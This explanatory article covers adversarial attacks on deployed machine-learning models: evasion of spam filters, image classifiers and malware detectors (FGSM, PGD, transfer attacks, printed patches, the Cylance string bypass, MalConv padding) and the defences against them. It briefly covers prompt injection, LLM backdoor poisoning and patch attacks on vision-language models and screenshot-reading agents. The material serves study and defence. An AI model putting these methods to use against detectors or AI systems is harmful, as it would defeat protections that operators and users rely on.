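# Attacks on deployed machine-learning models: evasion of classifiers and adversarial reprogramming

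## Deployed classifiers, their errors and their attackers

Evasion and adversarial reprogramming are two ways of attacking a deployed machine-learning model. An evasion attack alters an input so that the model misclassifies it. Adversarial reprogramming makes a fixed model perform a new task that the attacker chose, by transforming the task's inputs and reinterpreting the model's outputs. In both attacks, the attacker sends inputs as any other user does, and needs neither access to the training data nor any change to the model.

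Both attacks belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the field maintained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the earliest known work on evasion to 1988. By 2004, two groups of researchers had shown how senders could get messages past the simple spam filters of the time. A mail filter is still the easiest example for understanding how such attacks work.

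### From a message to a score, and from a score to a decision

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A mail filter, for example, classifies messages as harmful or harmless. Its developers start with many messages that people have already labelled, and a training algorithm adjusts the filter's internal numbers, called weights, until the filter's answers match the labels as closely as possible. The developers then put the filter into service, and its weights stay fixed while it classifies mail from outside. Researchers call this period the production stage, deployment or test time.

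In a very simple filter, each word has one weight. Suppose "prize" has a weight of 2.5, "urgent" 1.5 and "transfer" 1, and every message starts from −3. A message containing all three words then has a total of 2. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the total, converts any total to a score between 0 and 1. This message scores about 0.88. A higher score means a closer resemblance to the harmful mail in the training set. The score can be read as an 88% chance that the message is harmful only if someone has checked the scores against outcomes on a similar mix of mail. A modern filter may have millions of weights and also use links, headers and the sender's history, but it too can produce a single score.

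The operator picks a threshold, say 0.8, and the system raises an alarm for every message that scores above it, so the message at 0.88 goes to quarantine. The operator can move the threshold at any time by editing one setting, but changing the weights requires retraining the filter.

### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a harmless input that the system flags as harmful, such as an invoice sent to the spam folder. A false negative is a harmful input that the system lets through. The table gives invented counts for one day's mail of 10,000 messages, with the threshold at 0.8.

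| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 950 | 50 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Harmless messages | 90 (false positives) | 8,910 | 9,000 |
| All messages | 1,040 | 8,960 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of harmful messages that the filter flags, here 950 of 1,000, or 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, here 90 of 9,000, or 1%. The base rate is the share of all messages that are harmful, here 10%.

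Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these figures. The filter in the table is right about 98.6% of the time, but a filter that never flagged anything would be right 90% of the time. The detection rate and the false-positive rate each have their own denominator, so neither changes merely because the mix of mail changes. The share of alarms that are false does depend on the mix. It is 90 of 1,040 here, about 9%, and it rises steeply as harmful inputs become rarer, which matters a great deal for malware detectors.

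### The curve that a moving threshold traces

If the operator of this filter raises the threshold to 0.95, fewer honest messages end up in quarantine, but more harmful ones reach the inbox. The detection rate might drop to 80% and the false-positive rate to 0.1%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 might raise them to 99% and 6%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the pair of rates for each threshold, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis.

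The curve runs from a threshold so high that the filter flags nothing, where both rates are zero, to one so low that it flags everything, where both are 100%. Random scores would produce a straight diagonal between those ends. A good filter's curve bows away from the diagonal towards the upper left, where detection is high and false alarms are few. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area beneath it, which is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones. The area is convenient for comparing models, but it can mislead an operator. Two filters with equal areas may have very different detection rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and a busy mail system may have to run near that rate.

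Vassilev and colleagues note that anomaly detectors for computer systems need very low rates of both false positives and false negatives, and that trying to meet both demands at once leaves the models susceptible to attack.

Developers measure the curve on a fixed collection of messages. Once the classifier is in service, people who send harmful mail can rewrite it when they notice that it is not arriving, while people who send invoices carry on as before. The rewriting lowers the scores of harmful messages but leaves those of harmless ones unchanged. At the same threshold, the false-positive rate is still 1%, but the detection rate falls below 95%, perhaps far below. The operator can lower the threshold to catch the rewritten messages, but this also quarantines more harmless mail.

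### Gradients

An attacker has to know which changes to the input will lower the score. In the simple filter, the weights show this directly. Suppose that "meeting" has a weight of −1 and "minutes" −0.8, because both words appear mostly in ordinary office mail. Adding the two words to the message about the prize lowers its total from 2 to 0.2 and its score from 0.88 to 0.55. The message now passes with its request for money unchanged.

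Nobody can find the answer this way in a network with millions of weights, but a computer can calculate it. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each input value, giving the rate at which the output changes as that value changes. For a photograph, the list has an entry for every colour value of every pixel. If one entry is −0.002, raising that colour value by one unit lowers the score by about 0.002. One change of that size is too small to help an attacker, but thousands of them, each in the helpful direction, can together change the classification. Training uses the same mathematics to adjust the weights rather than the input.

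The word "little" is in the definition because gradients become less reliable further from the current input. When the simple filter's score is 0.88, for example, the gradient predicts that adding one "meeting" will lower the score by about 0.11, but the true drop is 0.15. Many attack methods therefore take a short step, compute the gradient again and take another.

This procedure suits images because a pixel can be made slightly brighter while the picture stays recognizable. Text is harder to adjust this way because a sender cannot add a fraction of a word. Network traffic and program files must also follow their own rules. Vassilev and colleagues describe two studies of classifiers for network traffic, malicious domains and phishing. Both found that methods carried over directly from images produced inputs that could not exist in practice. An attacker needs a change that lowers the classifier's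 score but leaves the message, connection or program working.

### What attackers know and what they want

Computing a gradient exactly requires the model's weights. An attacker who has them has white-box access, which is usual when a developer publishes a model for download. An attacker with black-box access can only send queries and see the answers. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box access more strictly, as full knowledge of the system including its training data, although in their chapter on evasion they require only knowledge of the architecture and weights. They call everything between white-box and black-box access gray-box, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its weights. Researchers study white-box attacks even where real attackers would rarely have such access, to find out how a defence holds up in the worst case, including against someone who knows exactly what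 the defence is.

Black-box attacks depend heavily on what the service returns. If it returns a score, the sender of the prize message can add one word at a time and keep only the words that lower the score. Zeroth-order optimisation does this more systematically. It improves an input, or any other set of numbers, by comparing the model's outputs under small random changes, and uses these comparisons in place of the gradient, which the attacker cannot compute. Other services return only the decision, delivered or quarantined, so most small changes have no visible effect. The Boundary Attack, the first evasion method for this setting, takes a random walk along the boundary between two classes and rejects any step that lands on the wrong side. Decision-only access slows the attack but does not prevent it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box techniques typically need fewer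 than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier.

An attacker can also develop the attack on a surrogate model, which the attacker holds and uses as a stand-in for the target. The attacker computes gradients on the surrogate, builds an altered input that fools it, and sends that input to the target. This often works, and several studies suggest the reason is that models trained for the same task have partly overlapping boundaries between their classes. Vassilev and colleagues cite work that ties success to the target's intrinsic vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. Some attackers train the surrogate on the target's outputs, while others never query the target until the attack is ready. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives a model only limited protection. Limiting queries and checking for suspicious ones make a model harder to copy, but an attacker with enough resources can get around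 these defenses.

Attackers differ in their goals as well as their knowledge. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, such as a face-recognition system identifying a stranger as a specific employee, while in an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do. Spammers and malware authors want missed detections, which are false negatives. False alarms can also help an attacker. Someone who can get large numbers of harmless messages flagged may wear down the people who review the quarantine, and the operator may end up raising the threshold for everyone.

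Some attackers want free use of the model. When a company offers a classifier or a chatbot for one purpose, outsiders may use it for another, and they may not care whether it answers its normal questions correctly. The company still pays for the computing power, but it has lost control over what the model is used for.

### Poisoning corrupts the training instead

Unlike these attacks, which all leave the model's weights unchanged, poisoning attacks alter them. The attacker inserts or changes training examples, or tampers with the weights directly, and the damage appears once the model is deployed.

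Adding words from legitimate mail to spam has opposite effects at the production and training stages. In production, the words lower the spam score of the one message that contains them. In a 2008 study that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers filled messages with long runs of such words and designed them to enter the training set labelled as spam. A filter trained on those messages came to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and flagged more legitimate mail. Such an attack raises the spam scores of everyone's mail for as long as the filter remains in use.

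Poisoning a model does not always require much data. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports a joint study by the Alan Turing Institute, the AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which 250 tampered documents were enough to open a backdoor in a large language model. A backdoor is a hidden response that the model gives only when an input contains a trigger. The attacker plants the response during training and sends the trigger afterwards.

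Retraining further blurs the line between evasion and poisoning. Incoming mail changes over time, which is known as drift, so operators retrain their filters on recent messages, and an attacker can exploit this. Vassilev and colleagues report that around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to shift its spam classifier so that later malicious messages would pass. These emails reached a deployed system in the same way as any others, but they count as poisoning because they were meant to alter the next version of the filter, whereas an evasion attack only tries to get the altered message itself through.

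### How NIST classifies attacks on deployed models

The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, separates predictive AI, which includes classifiers, from generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, what the attacker can control and what the attacker knows. Three of the goals are familiar from computer security, namely breaking a system's availability, integrity or privacy. The taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse, for generative models.

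| Attacker's goal | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Break availability | Energy-latency attacks | Direct and indirect prompt injection |
| Break integrity | Evasion, with black-box evasion as a separate entry | Direct and indirect prompt injection |
| Break privacy | Model extraction; inference about training data | Extraction of prompts, training data or users' information |
| Enable misuse | No such category | Prompt injection, including jailbreaks |

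An energy-latency attack uses inputs that make a model run slowly and use more energy. Model extraction uses queries to recover information about a model's architecture or weights, often to prepare for a stronger attack. In prompt injection, the attacker supplies text that overrides the application developer's instructions. The attacker either types the text in directly or, in indirect prompt injection, plants it in a document or web page that the model will read. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its owner has tried to block.

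The 2025 edition has no entry for adversarial reprogramming in its index of attacks or its glossary, and its chapters on predictive and generative AI do not discuss it.

On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a public draft of a successor, with comments open until December 18. The draft focuses on agentic systems, in which a model uses software tools to carry out tasks, and adds a separate index of attacks on them. It uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the earlier edition used "AI"; ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* attributes the change to an executive order on the vocabulary of federal agencies. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Hamin, Vassilev, Oprea and two others (2026) list evasion, data poisoning, privacy breach and abuse among the draft's keywords. Neither the keywords nor the abstract mention reprogramming.

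The omission is understandable, because reprogramming doesn't fit neatly into the existing categories. NIST defines an integrity violation as forcing a system to perform poorly against its intended objectives and to produce outputs that serve the attacker's. A reprogrammed image classifier arguably meets that definition, yet nobody who relies on the classifier receives a wrong answer. Misuse seems closer, but NIST reserves that category for generative models and defines it as getting around technical restrictions imposed by the owner. A customer-service chatbot told to discuss only orders and refunds has such a restriction, but an image classifier usually has none, because its owner never expected anyone to want to use it for anything else.

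## Altered images that image-recognition models misread

An attacker who can compute a classifier's gradient can tell whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to change the classifier's answer. Researchers who study evasion set a limit in advance on how much the attacker may change the image, usually one so small that a person would give the altered image the same label as the original. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a photograph of a banana with one of a toaster, and the classifier's new answer would reveal no flaw.

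### The attacker's problem as a formula

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the problem in a form that has since become standard. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

maximize L(θ, x + δ, y), with δ in S

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label, and θ is the model's weights, which the attacker cannot change. S is the set of permitted perturbations δ. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. If the correct label is "banana" and the model gives it a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01. At a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Training lowers the loss by adjusting θ, while the attacker raises it by adjusting δ. In a targeted attack,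 the attacker instead lowers the loss for the chosen wrong label.

Most image studies let each colour value change by at most a small amount, ε (epsilon). The standard test for small photographs allows a change of up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Another common rule limits the combined size of all the changes, so the attacker can alter a few pixels strongly or many slightly.

The limit on changes has to suit the images. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier defence with a reported accuracy of 70% against changes of up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Within that limit, an attacker could turn every image the same uniform grey, and no classifier could then tell them apart. The defence had been tested only against a weak attack. For malware, the permitted changes are quite different because the altered file must still run.

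### Why tiny changes add up

In a simple example, a classifier reads a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It multiplies each of the 10,000 values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. To raise the total, an attacker adds 0.01 to each pixel with a positive weight and subtracts 0.01 from the others. Each change raises the total by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so all 10,000 together raise it by 1.0. No single pixel changes visibly, because 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. If the total was −0.5 before the attack, it is now 0.5, and the classifier's score, calculated with the same formula as the mail filter's, rises from 0.38 to 0.62.

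Random changes of the same size would do almost nothing. If a coin toss decided whether each pixel became lighter or darker, most of the effects would cancel out, and the total would typically move by about 0.01, a hundredth as much. A classifier can therefore work well on grainy photos and still misread a photo that someone has deliberately changed by no more than the grain does.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general rule that changing each of n inputs by ε can move their weighted sum by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights. The effect grows with the number of pixels even though the maximum change per pixel stays the same. They argued that this makes neural networks vulnerable, because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train.

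The arithmetic is exact for a linear classifier, but for a deep network it is only a guide to why so many small changes can have a large effect. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation's central assumption, that a network behaves linearly between an image and its altered version. The two images lay in different linear regions, and the network was markedly less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction.

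### One step or many

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the linear argument into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(θ, x, y))

∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. This is the best possible attack on the 10,000-pixel classifier. It needs only one gradient calculation, and it also worked on deep networks. On MNIST, a test set of handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The permitted change was large, a quarter of the range from black to white, but people can still read such digits easily.

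Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single long step with many short ones and computes a new gradient for each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(θ, xₜ, y)))

At each step, the attacker changes every pixel of the current image xₜ by a small amount α. If a pixel then differs from its original value by more than ε, the projection Π sets it to the nearest permitted value. With ε = 8 and α = 2, for example, a pixel whose original value is 100 must stay between 92 and 108. If a step moves it from 107 to 109, the projection sets it to 108. Attackers often start from a random point within the permitted set, and they may repeat the procedure from several such points.

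PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss may have many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues examined this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different peaks of nearly equal height, with no outliers. They conjectured that a model able to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that uses only gradients. A network they had trained to resist attack classified 56.1% of small photographs correctly under FGSM, which takes one step, but only 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have overstated the network's robustness.

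### The discoveries of 2013

Earlier evasion methods worked only on linear classifiers and a few related types. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) extended these methods to any classifier with a score whose gradient an attacker can compute, including neural networks. They tested the method on handwritten digits and malicious PDF files.

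Biggio and colleagues' attacker pushes the score as low as the permitted distance allows, because the operator could catch an input that scored just below the threshold by moving the threshold slightly. They also noticed that following the gradient can lead to inputs unlike anything in the training data, where a surrogate's scores are a poor guide to the target's. They therefore added a term to the formula that pulls the altered input towards known legitimate examples. The attacker then has to change the input more, but can be more confident that it will get past the real classifier.

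Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a model give it a chosen wrong label. With changes that people could hardly see, they got AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich".

They also added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. The same network got none of the adversarial examples right, although their distortion was about a sixteenth as strong. Some of the adversarial examples also misled networks with different designs or networks trained on entirely separate sets of digits.

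### Images that carry over to other models

Szegedy and colleagues had measured this carry-over, known as transfer, mainly on handwritten digits. Liu, Chen and colleagues studied it in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), using 100 photographs and five large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When they built untargeted examples on one network, each of the other four misclassified at least 61% of them. Targeted examples transferred far less often, with another network giving the chosen wrong label at most 4% of the time.

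Liu and colleagues then built each targeted image against four networks at once, reasoning that a change that misled all four would depend less on the quirks of any one. The fifth network, which they had not used to build the images, now gave the chosen label for 11% to 46% of them, depending on which network was held out. The changes were typically about 30 brightness levels out of 255, well above the limit of 8 in the standard test for small photographs.

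The researchers also sent images to Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service. They did not know its model or training data, and they did not use its answers to train a surrogate. Of the 100 targeted images built using a single network, 57% received labels unrelated to the original picture, and 2% received labels close to the attacker's target. For the 100 images built using four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. Clarifai labeled one photograph of rose hips, altered so that the surrogates would classify it as a Buddhist shrine, "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". Because Clarifai's labels differed from ImageNet's, the researchers had to judge by eye whether a label was close enough, so the percentages are approximate.

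Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that perturbations transfer because different networks learn similar weights, so a perturbation aligned with one network's weights is also aligned with another's. Liu and colleagues found that this does not hold for large networks, since the gradients of their five models were almost at right angles to one another. But the boundaries around the correct class lay in similar places, which fits the explanation that the boundaries of different models partly overlap.

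Attackers now use the same approach against commercial chat models that accept images. These models describe a picture in free text rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels, so Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, use a second image as the target. They alter the source image until several freely available image encoders, the components that turn a picture into lists of numbers for a language model to process, produce similar numbers for both images. The attack matches the overall content and smaller regions of the two pictures, and it varies the brightness and colour balance during the process so that the result depends less on any one encoder. When asked to describe the altered image, commercial models described things that belonged to the target, although the picture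 still looked like the original.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that direct transfer works less well on closed commercial models than on open ones, because the closed models differ more from the attacker's surrogates. In the tests in *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), small models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series resisted transferred attacks better than small GPT-4.1 models. An attacker without access to the target may fail many times, but one success is enough for some purposes.

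### From invisible noise to printed patches

All these attacks assume that the attacker can alter the image file. When a model gets its images from a camera, the attacker usually controls only an object in front of the camera. By 2017 researchers had printed altered images that still misled classifiers when photographed, 3D-printed a turtle that networks classified as a rifle, and designed spectacle frames that fooled face-recognition software.

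Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on hiding the change. They filled a small area with a conspicuous pattern and left the rest of the scene alone. In terms of the formula, the permitted set now allows any change inside the patch and none outside it. The patch p is the one that maximizes the average of

log Pr(target label | A(p, x, l, t))

where A turns or resizes the patch according to a transformation t and pastes it onto a photograph x at a location l. The average runs over many photographs, locations and transformations, a technique called Expectation over Transformation. A patch that scores well on this average does not depend on a particular background or an exact position, so an attacker can print it without knowing where someone will use it.

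In the best-known demonstration, a network classified a photograph of a table with a banana on it as "banana" with 97% confidence. When Brown and colleagues put a printed sticker beside the banana, the network classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. The sticker worked much better than a picture of a real toaster. They believe that a classifier allowed only one label per photograph learns to pick out the most prominent object, and that the sticker is more prominent to the network than any real object. They expected a system that labels each object separately to label the sticker a toaster and everything else correctly.

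The patch had some effect on a third-party phone app, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. The researchers had not used the app's model to build the patch.

### "Should I stop or go?"

NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, a January 2026 post by Joseph Lucas, applies both kinds of attack to vision-language models, a newer type of model that takes a picture and a question and answers in text. Lucas used a three-billion-weight version of PaliGemma 2, an open model from Google. Its encoder, SigLIP, converts the picture into tokens, the units that a language model processes. The system passes these tokens, along with those of the question, to the language model Gemma 2, which writes the answer.

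The picture showed a red traffic light, and the question was always "should I stop or go?" The model answered "stop" when given the original picture. Lucas assumed white-box access, in which the attacker has the complete model and knows the question, but let the attacker change only the image. In the main test, the attacker could alter every pixel.

A language model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, and in this set-up the model always chose the token with the highest logit. Lucas could therefore treat it as a classifier with one class per token. The attack used PGD to increase the logit for "go" minus the logit for "stop".

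| PGD step | Logit for "stop" | Logit for "go" | Preferred of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.1 | 11.8 | stop |
| 8 | 9.1 | 13.3 | go |
| 12 | 7.0 | 13.6 | go |
| 20 | 5.6 | 13.7 | go |

If two logits differ by d, the token with the higher logit is e^d times as likely as the other. After four steps, the model still assigned "stop" almost four times the probability of "go". After 20 steps, it assigned "go" about 3,400 times the probability of "stop". Most of the change came from the falling logit for "stop", while the logit for "go" rose little after the eighth step.

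Lucas then ran the same procedure with "eject" as the target, and the model output "eject". A conventional classifier with only the classes "stop" and "go" could not have produced that output. Any program that acts on a vision-language model's output therefore has to handle answers its developers didn't anticipate, for instance by rejecting everything except "stop" and "go".

The test involved one picture, one question and one fairly small model. Lucas gives no success rate over many images and no figure for the size of the perturbation, saying only that it did not take much. He did not try the altered picture on a second model. The result shows that the gradient methods of the 2010s carry over to this type of model, but not how often an attacker would succeed against a vehicle, which has a moving camera and other sensors.

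Lucas also restricted the attacker to a white square in the picture, to imitate a sticker. This worked too, but the patch was so sensitive to position, lighting and camera noise that he considered it unlikely to succeed as a real sticker. He recommends Expectation over Transformation for making a sturdier patch. This sensitivity may matter less for an AI agent that operates a computer, because the agent works from screenshots. An attacker could place the patch in a banner advertisement, where shadows and camera noise do not arise. The patch could also be conspicuous if nobody is watching the screen.

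Other researchers have tested patches on more complete systems. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to attack three driving systems built on vision-language models, with only black-box access. All three were severely vulnerable, and the errors persisted over many consecutive frames, although a simulator leaves out much of what happens on a road. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang et al. placed a small coloured patch in view of a robot's camera, which reduced the robot's success rate in simulated tasks by up to 100%.

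### Training on attacked images

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model while they are training it. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as

minimize over θ the average of [ maximize over δ in S the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attacker's problem, so for each batch of training images the developer runs PGD to find damaging perturbations. The outer part is ordinary training, in which the developer adjusts the weights so that the model labels the altered images correctly. Each batch needs new perturbations because the weights have changed. Seven PGD steps require seven extra gradient computations for every adjustment of the weights.

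Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried training with FGSM, which needs less computation. It reduced their digit classifier's error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise of the same size had almost no effect. Mądry and colleagues found that a model trained with FGSM may learn to resist only that one-step attack. When the permitted change was large, such networks had no resistance to PGD. Training with PGD worked much better, and their digit classifier trained this way still classified 89.3% of images correctly under the strongest attack they tried.

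Photographs were harder. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues' network classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the adversarially trained version classified 45.8% correctly. Accuracy on unaltered images fell partly because the model has to give the same label to every permitted variation of an image, which requires a much more complicated boundary between the classes. Larger networks did better under adversarial training, while some small ones assigned every image to the same class.

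Measuring progress since then has been difficult because developers tend to test their defences with attacks that are too weak. AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, was a response to this problem. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that AutoAttack's developers used it to re-examine more than 50 defended models and found that the resistance claimed for most of them was more than ten percentage points too high. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. It uses AutoAttack and adds the results of stronger attacks where researchers have found them. One model on the CIFAR-10 list scored 71.28% against AutoAttack but 64.20% against an attack that included images transferred from a related model.

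The table gives the best robust accuracy in 2026 on three standard test sets. The figures for ImageNet and for the best ordinary models come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones.

| Test set | Permitted change per colour value (of 255) | Most robust model, unaltered images | Most robust model, under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
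|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

Adversarial training makes a large difference, since an ordinary model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack. But an attacker can still change the best defended model's answer for about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the leading model on RobustBench fails on more than half of the attacked images. The ImageNet figure may be slightly too high because it rests on AutoAttack alone, and attacks tailored to the same method lowered its results on the two CIFAR sets by more than two points each.

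The last column overstates how much accuracy the defence loses on ordinary images, because the best ordinary models also have better designs. Bunzel therefore compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. The average loss of ordinary accuracy was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is the most reliable because every comparison there used the same design. At that rate, a service that classified a million images a day would make about 85,000 more mistakes a day, even when nobody was attacking it.

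Some researchers have argued on theoretical grounds that the loss is unavoidable, while others have argued that better training can remove it. Newer models lose less. On ImageNet, the average ordinary accuracy of robust models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. The leaderboard has no models from after 2024, so it cannot show whether later methods have narrowed the gap further.

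Robust accuracy also depends on the attacker making only the permitted changes. When Mądry and colleagues allowed slightly larger changes than their digit classifier had been trained on, its accuracy fell sharply. A printed patch is not restricted by the limit on changes to each colour value. Adversarial training also does little to prevent reprogramming, in which the attacker need not keep the input close to any original image.

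## Windows malware detectors and disguised files

Changing a single byte of a program's instructions can make it crash, so an attacker has much less freedom in disguising malware than in altering a photograph.

Many detectors classify a file without running it, a method called static analysis. They compute a list of features, which are measurements such as the file's size or how random its bytes look. The features often include the program's imports, which are the operating-system functions it is set up to call, such as those that open a file or connect to a network. A classifier then turns the features into a score. Other detectors run the file on an isolated machine and monitor what it does, which takes longer.

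### Feature space and problem space

A static detector computes f(φ(z)), where φ extracts features from the file z and f classifies them. Feature space contains all possible lists of features, and problem space contains the files. For an image classifier the two spaces are almost the same, because the features are the pixel values. An attacker who has calculated better pixel values can save them as a picture.

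With malware, the gradient of the classifier f shows which features to change, but the attacker then needs a real file with those features. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) call this the inverse mapping problem in *REPLICANT*. The feature extractor φ discards information and has no gradient, so nobody can run it backwards from a list of features to a program.

Suppose a detector gives weight to an encryption import, and the gradient shows that removing the import would lower a ransomware file's score. Removing it may also leave the ransomware unable to lock files. The features also depend on one another. Adding a block of code changes the file's size, its byte statistics and perhaps its imports at once, so some combinations of feature values don't occur in any working program.

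Attackers therefore mostly add to a file, because adding an unused import leaves the original instructions alone, whereas removing an import may break them. Even additions have narrow limits on Windows. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) uses a collection of Windows files with 2,381 features each. It treats only 17 of those features as changeable without damage to the file, and assumes that an attacker can raise their values but not lower them.

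McFadden and colleagues list four conditions for a problem-space attack. The attacker must be able to make the change in practice, the malware must behave as before, the result should look plausible to a person inspecting it, and the change must survive any clean-up the detector performs before classification. A study that alters only lists of features can show how sensitive a classifier is, but its success rate applies to real malware only if files with those features exist.

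### The Cylance bypass of 2019

In July 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber announced a way to bypass CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product built around a neural network. The most reliable account is *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. Skylight's researchers studied the product and learned which features most affected its classifications. They found that adding text strings from a harmless program to a malicious file, without rewriting the malware, made the product classify most such files as benign.

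The strings came from an online game. Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) reports that Cylance had whitelisted certain families of programs to prevent false alarms, which gave those programs' features enough weight to override signs of malware elsewhere in a file. The product scored files from −1,000, the most malicious, to 1,000. Adding the strings raised the score of the password-stealing tool Mimikatz from −799 to 998, and that of the WannaCry ransomware from −1,000 to 545. The words "meeting" and "minutes" had the same effect on the simple mail filter, although its weights came from ordinary training.

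Skylight tried the change on 384 malicious files, and about 84% evaded detection. The product also failed to catch the malware when the researchers ran altered files on a protected machine. In Cylance's own tests, the attack succeeded 50% of the time, and SC Media reported that the company disputed the description "universal bypass". The CERT Coordination Center judged that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

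Cylance released a patch on July 21, three days after the announcement. The company added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features had disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published strings from working and make similar ones harder to find. It also thought attackers could almost certainly still manipulate the remaining features, and it advised developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

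Adi Ashkenazy, Skylight's chief executive, told Vice that the repair would be difficult because removing the bias towards games might bring back Cylance's false alarms on them. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, expected retraining to be quick, but accepted that the model might have given certain features too much weight as evidence that a file was good.

### Padding a file that a network reads byte by byte

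MalConv, a neural network from 2018, reads a file's raw bytes instead of features designed by people. This seems to make it easy to evade, because Windows normally ignores extra bytes at the end of a program. Researchers soon proposed several attacks that add such bytes or alter little-used parts of the file's header. Yang and colleagues describe the success rates of these attacks as high.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) repeated some of these attacks in November 2026, using 1,000 malicious files that a newly trained copy of MalConv detected.

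| Change to the file | Share of files that evaded MalConv |
|---|---|
| Random padding, 1 to 100 KB | 0% |
| Padding taken from benign files | 0–1% |
| Altered header | 0.1% |
| Padding chosen with the network's gradient, 1 KB | 2.6% |
| Padding chosen with the network's gradient, 10 KB | 16.8% |

As with images, only changes guided by the gradient had much effect, and these require white-box access. A larger block of padding also gives the attacker more bytes to adjust. Bytes are harder to adjust than pixels because consecutive byte values can have unrelated meanings, whereas a pixel of brightness 101 is only slightly brighter than one of brightness 100. The gradient is therefore a poorer guide to which byte to choose.

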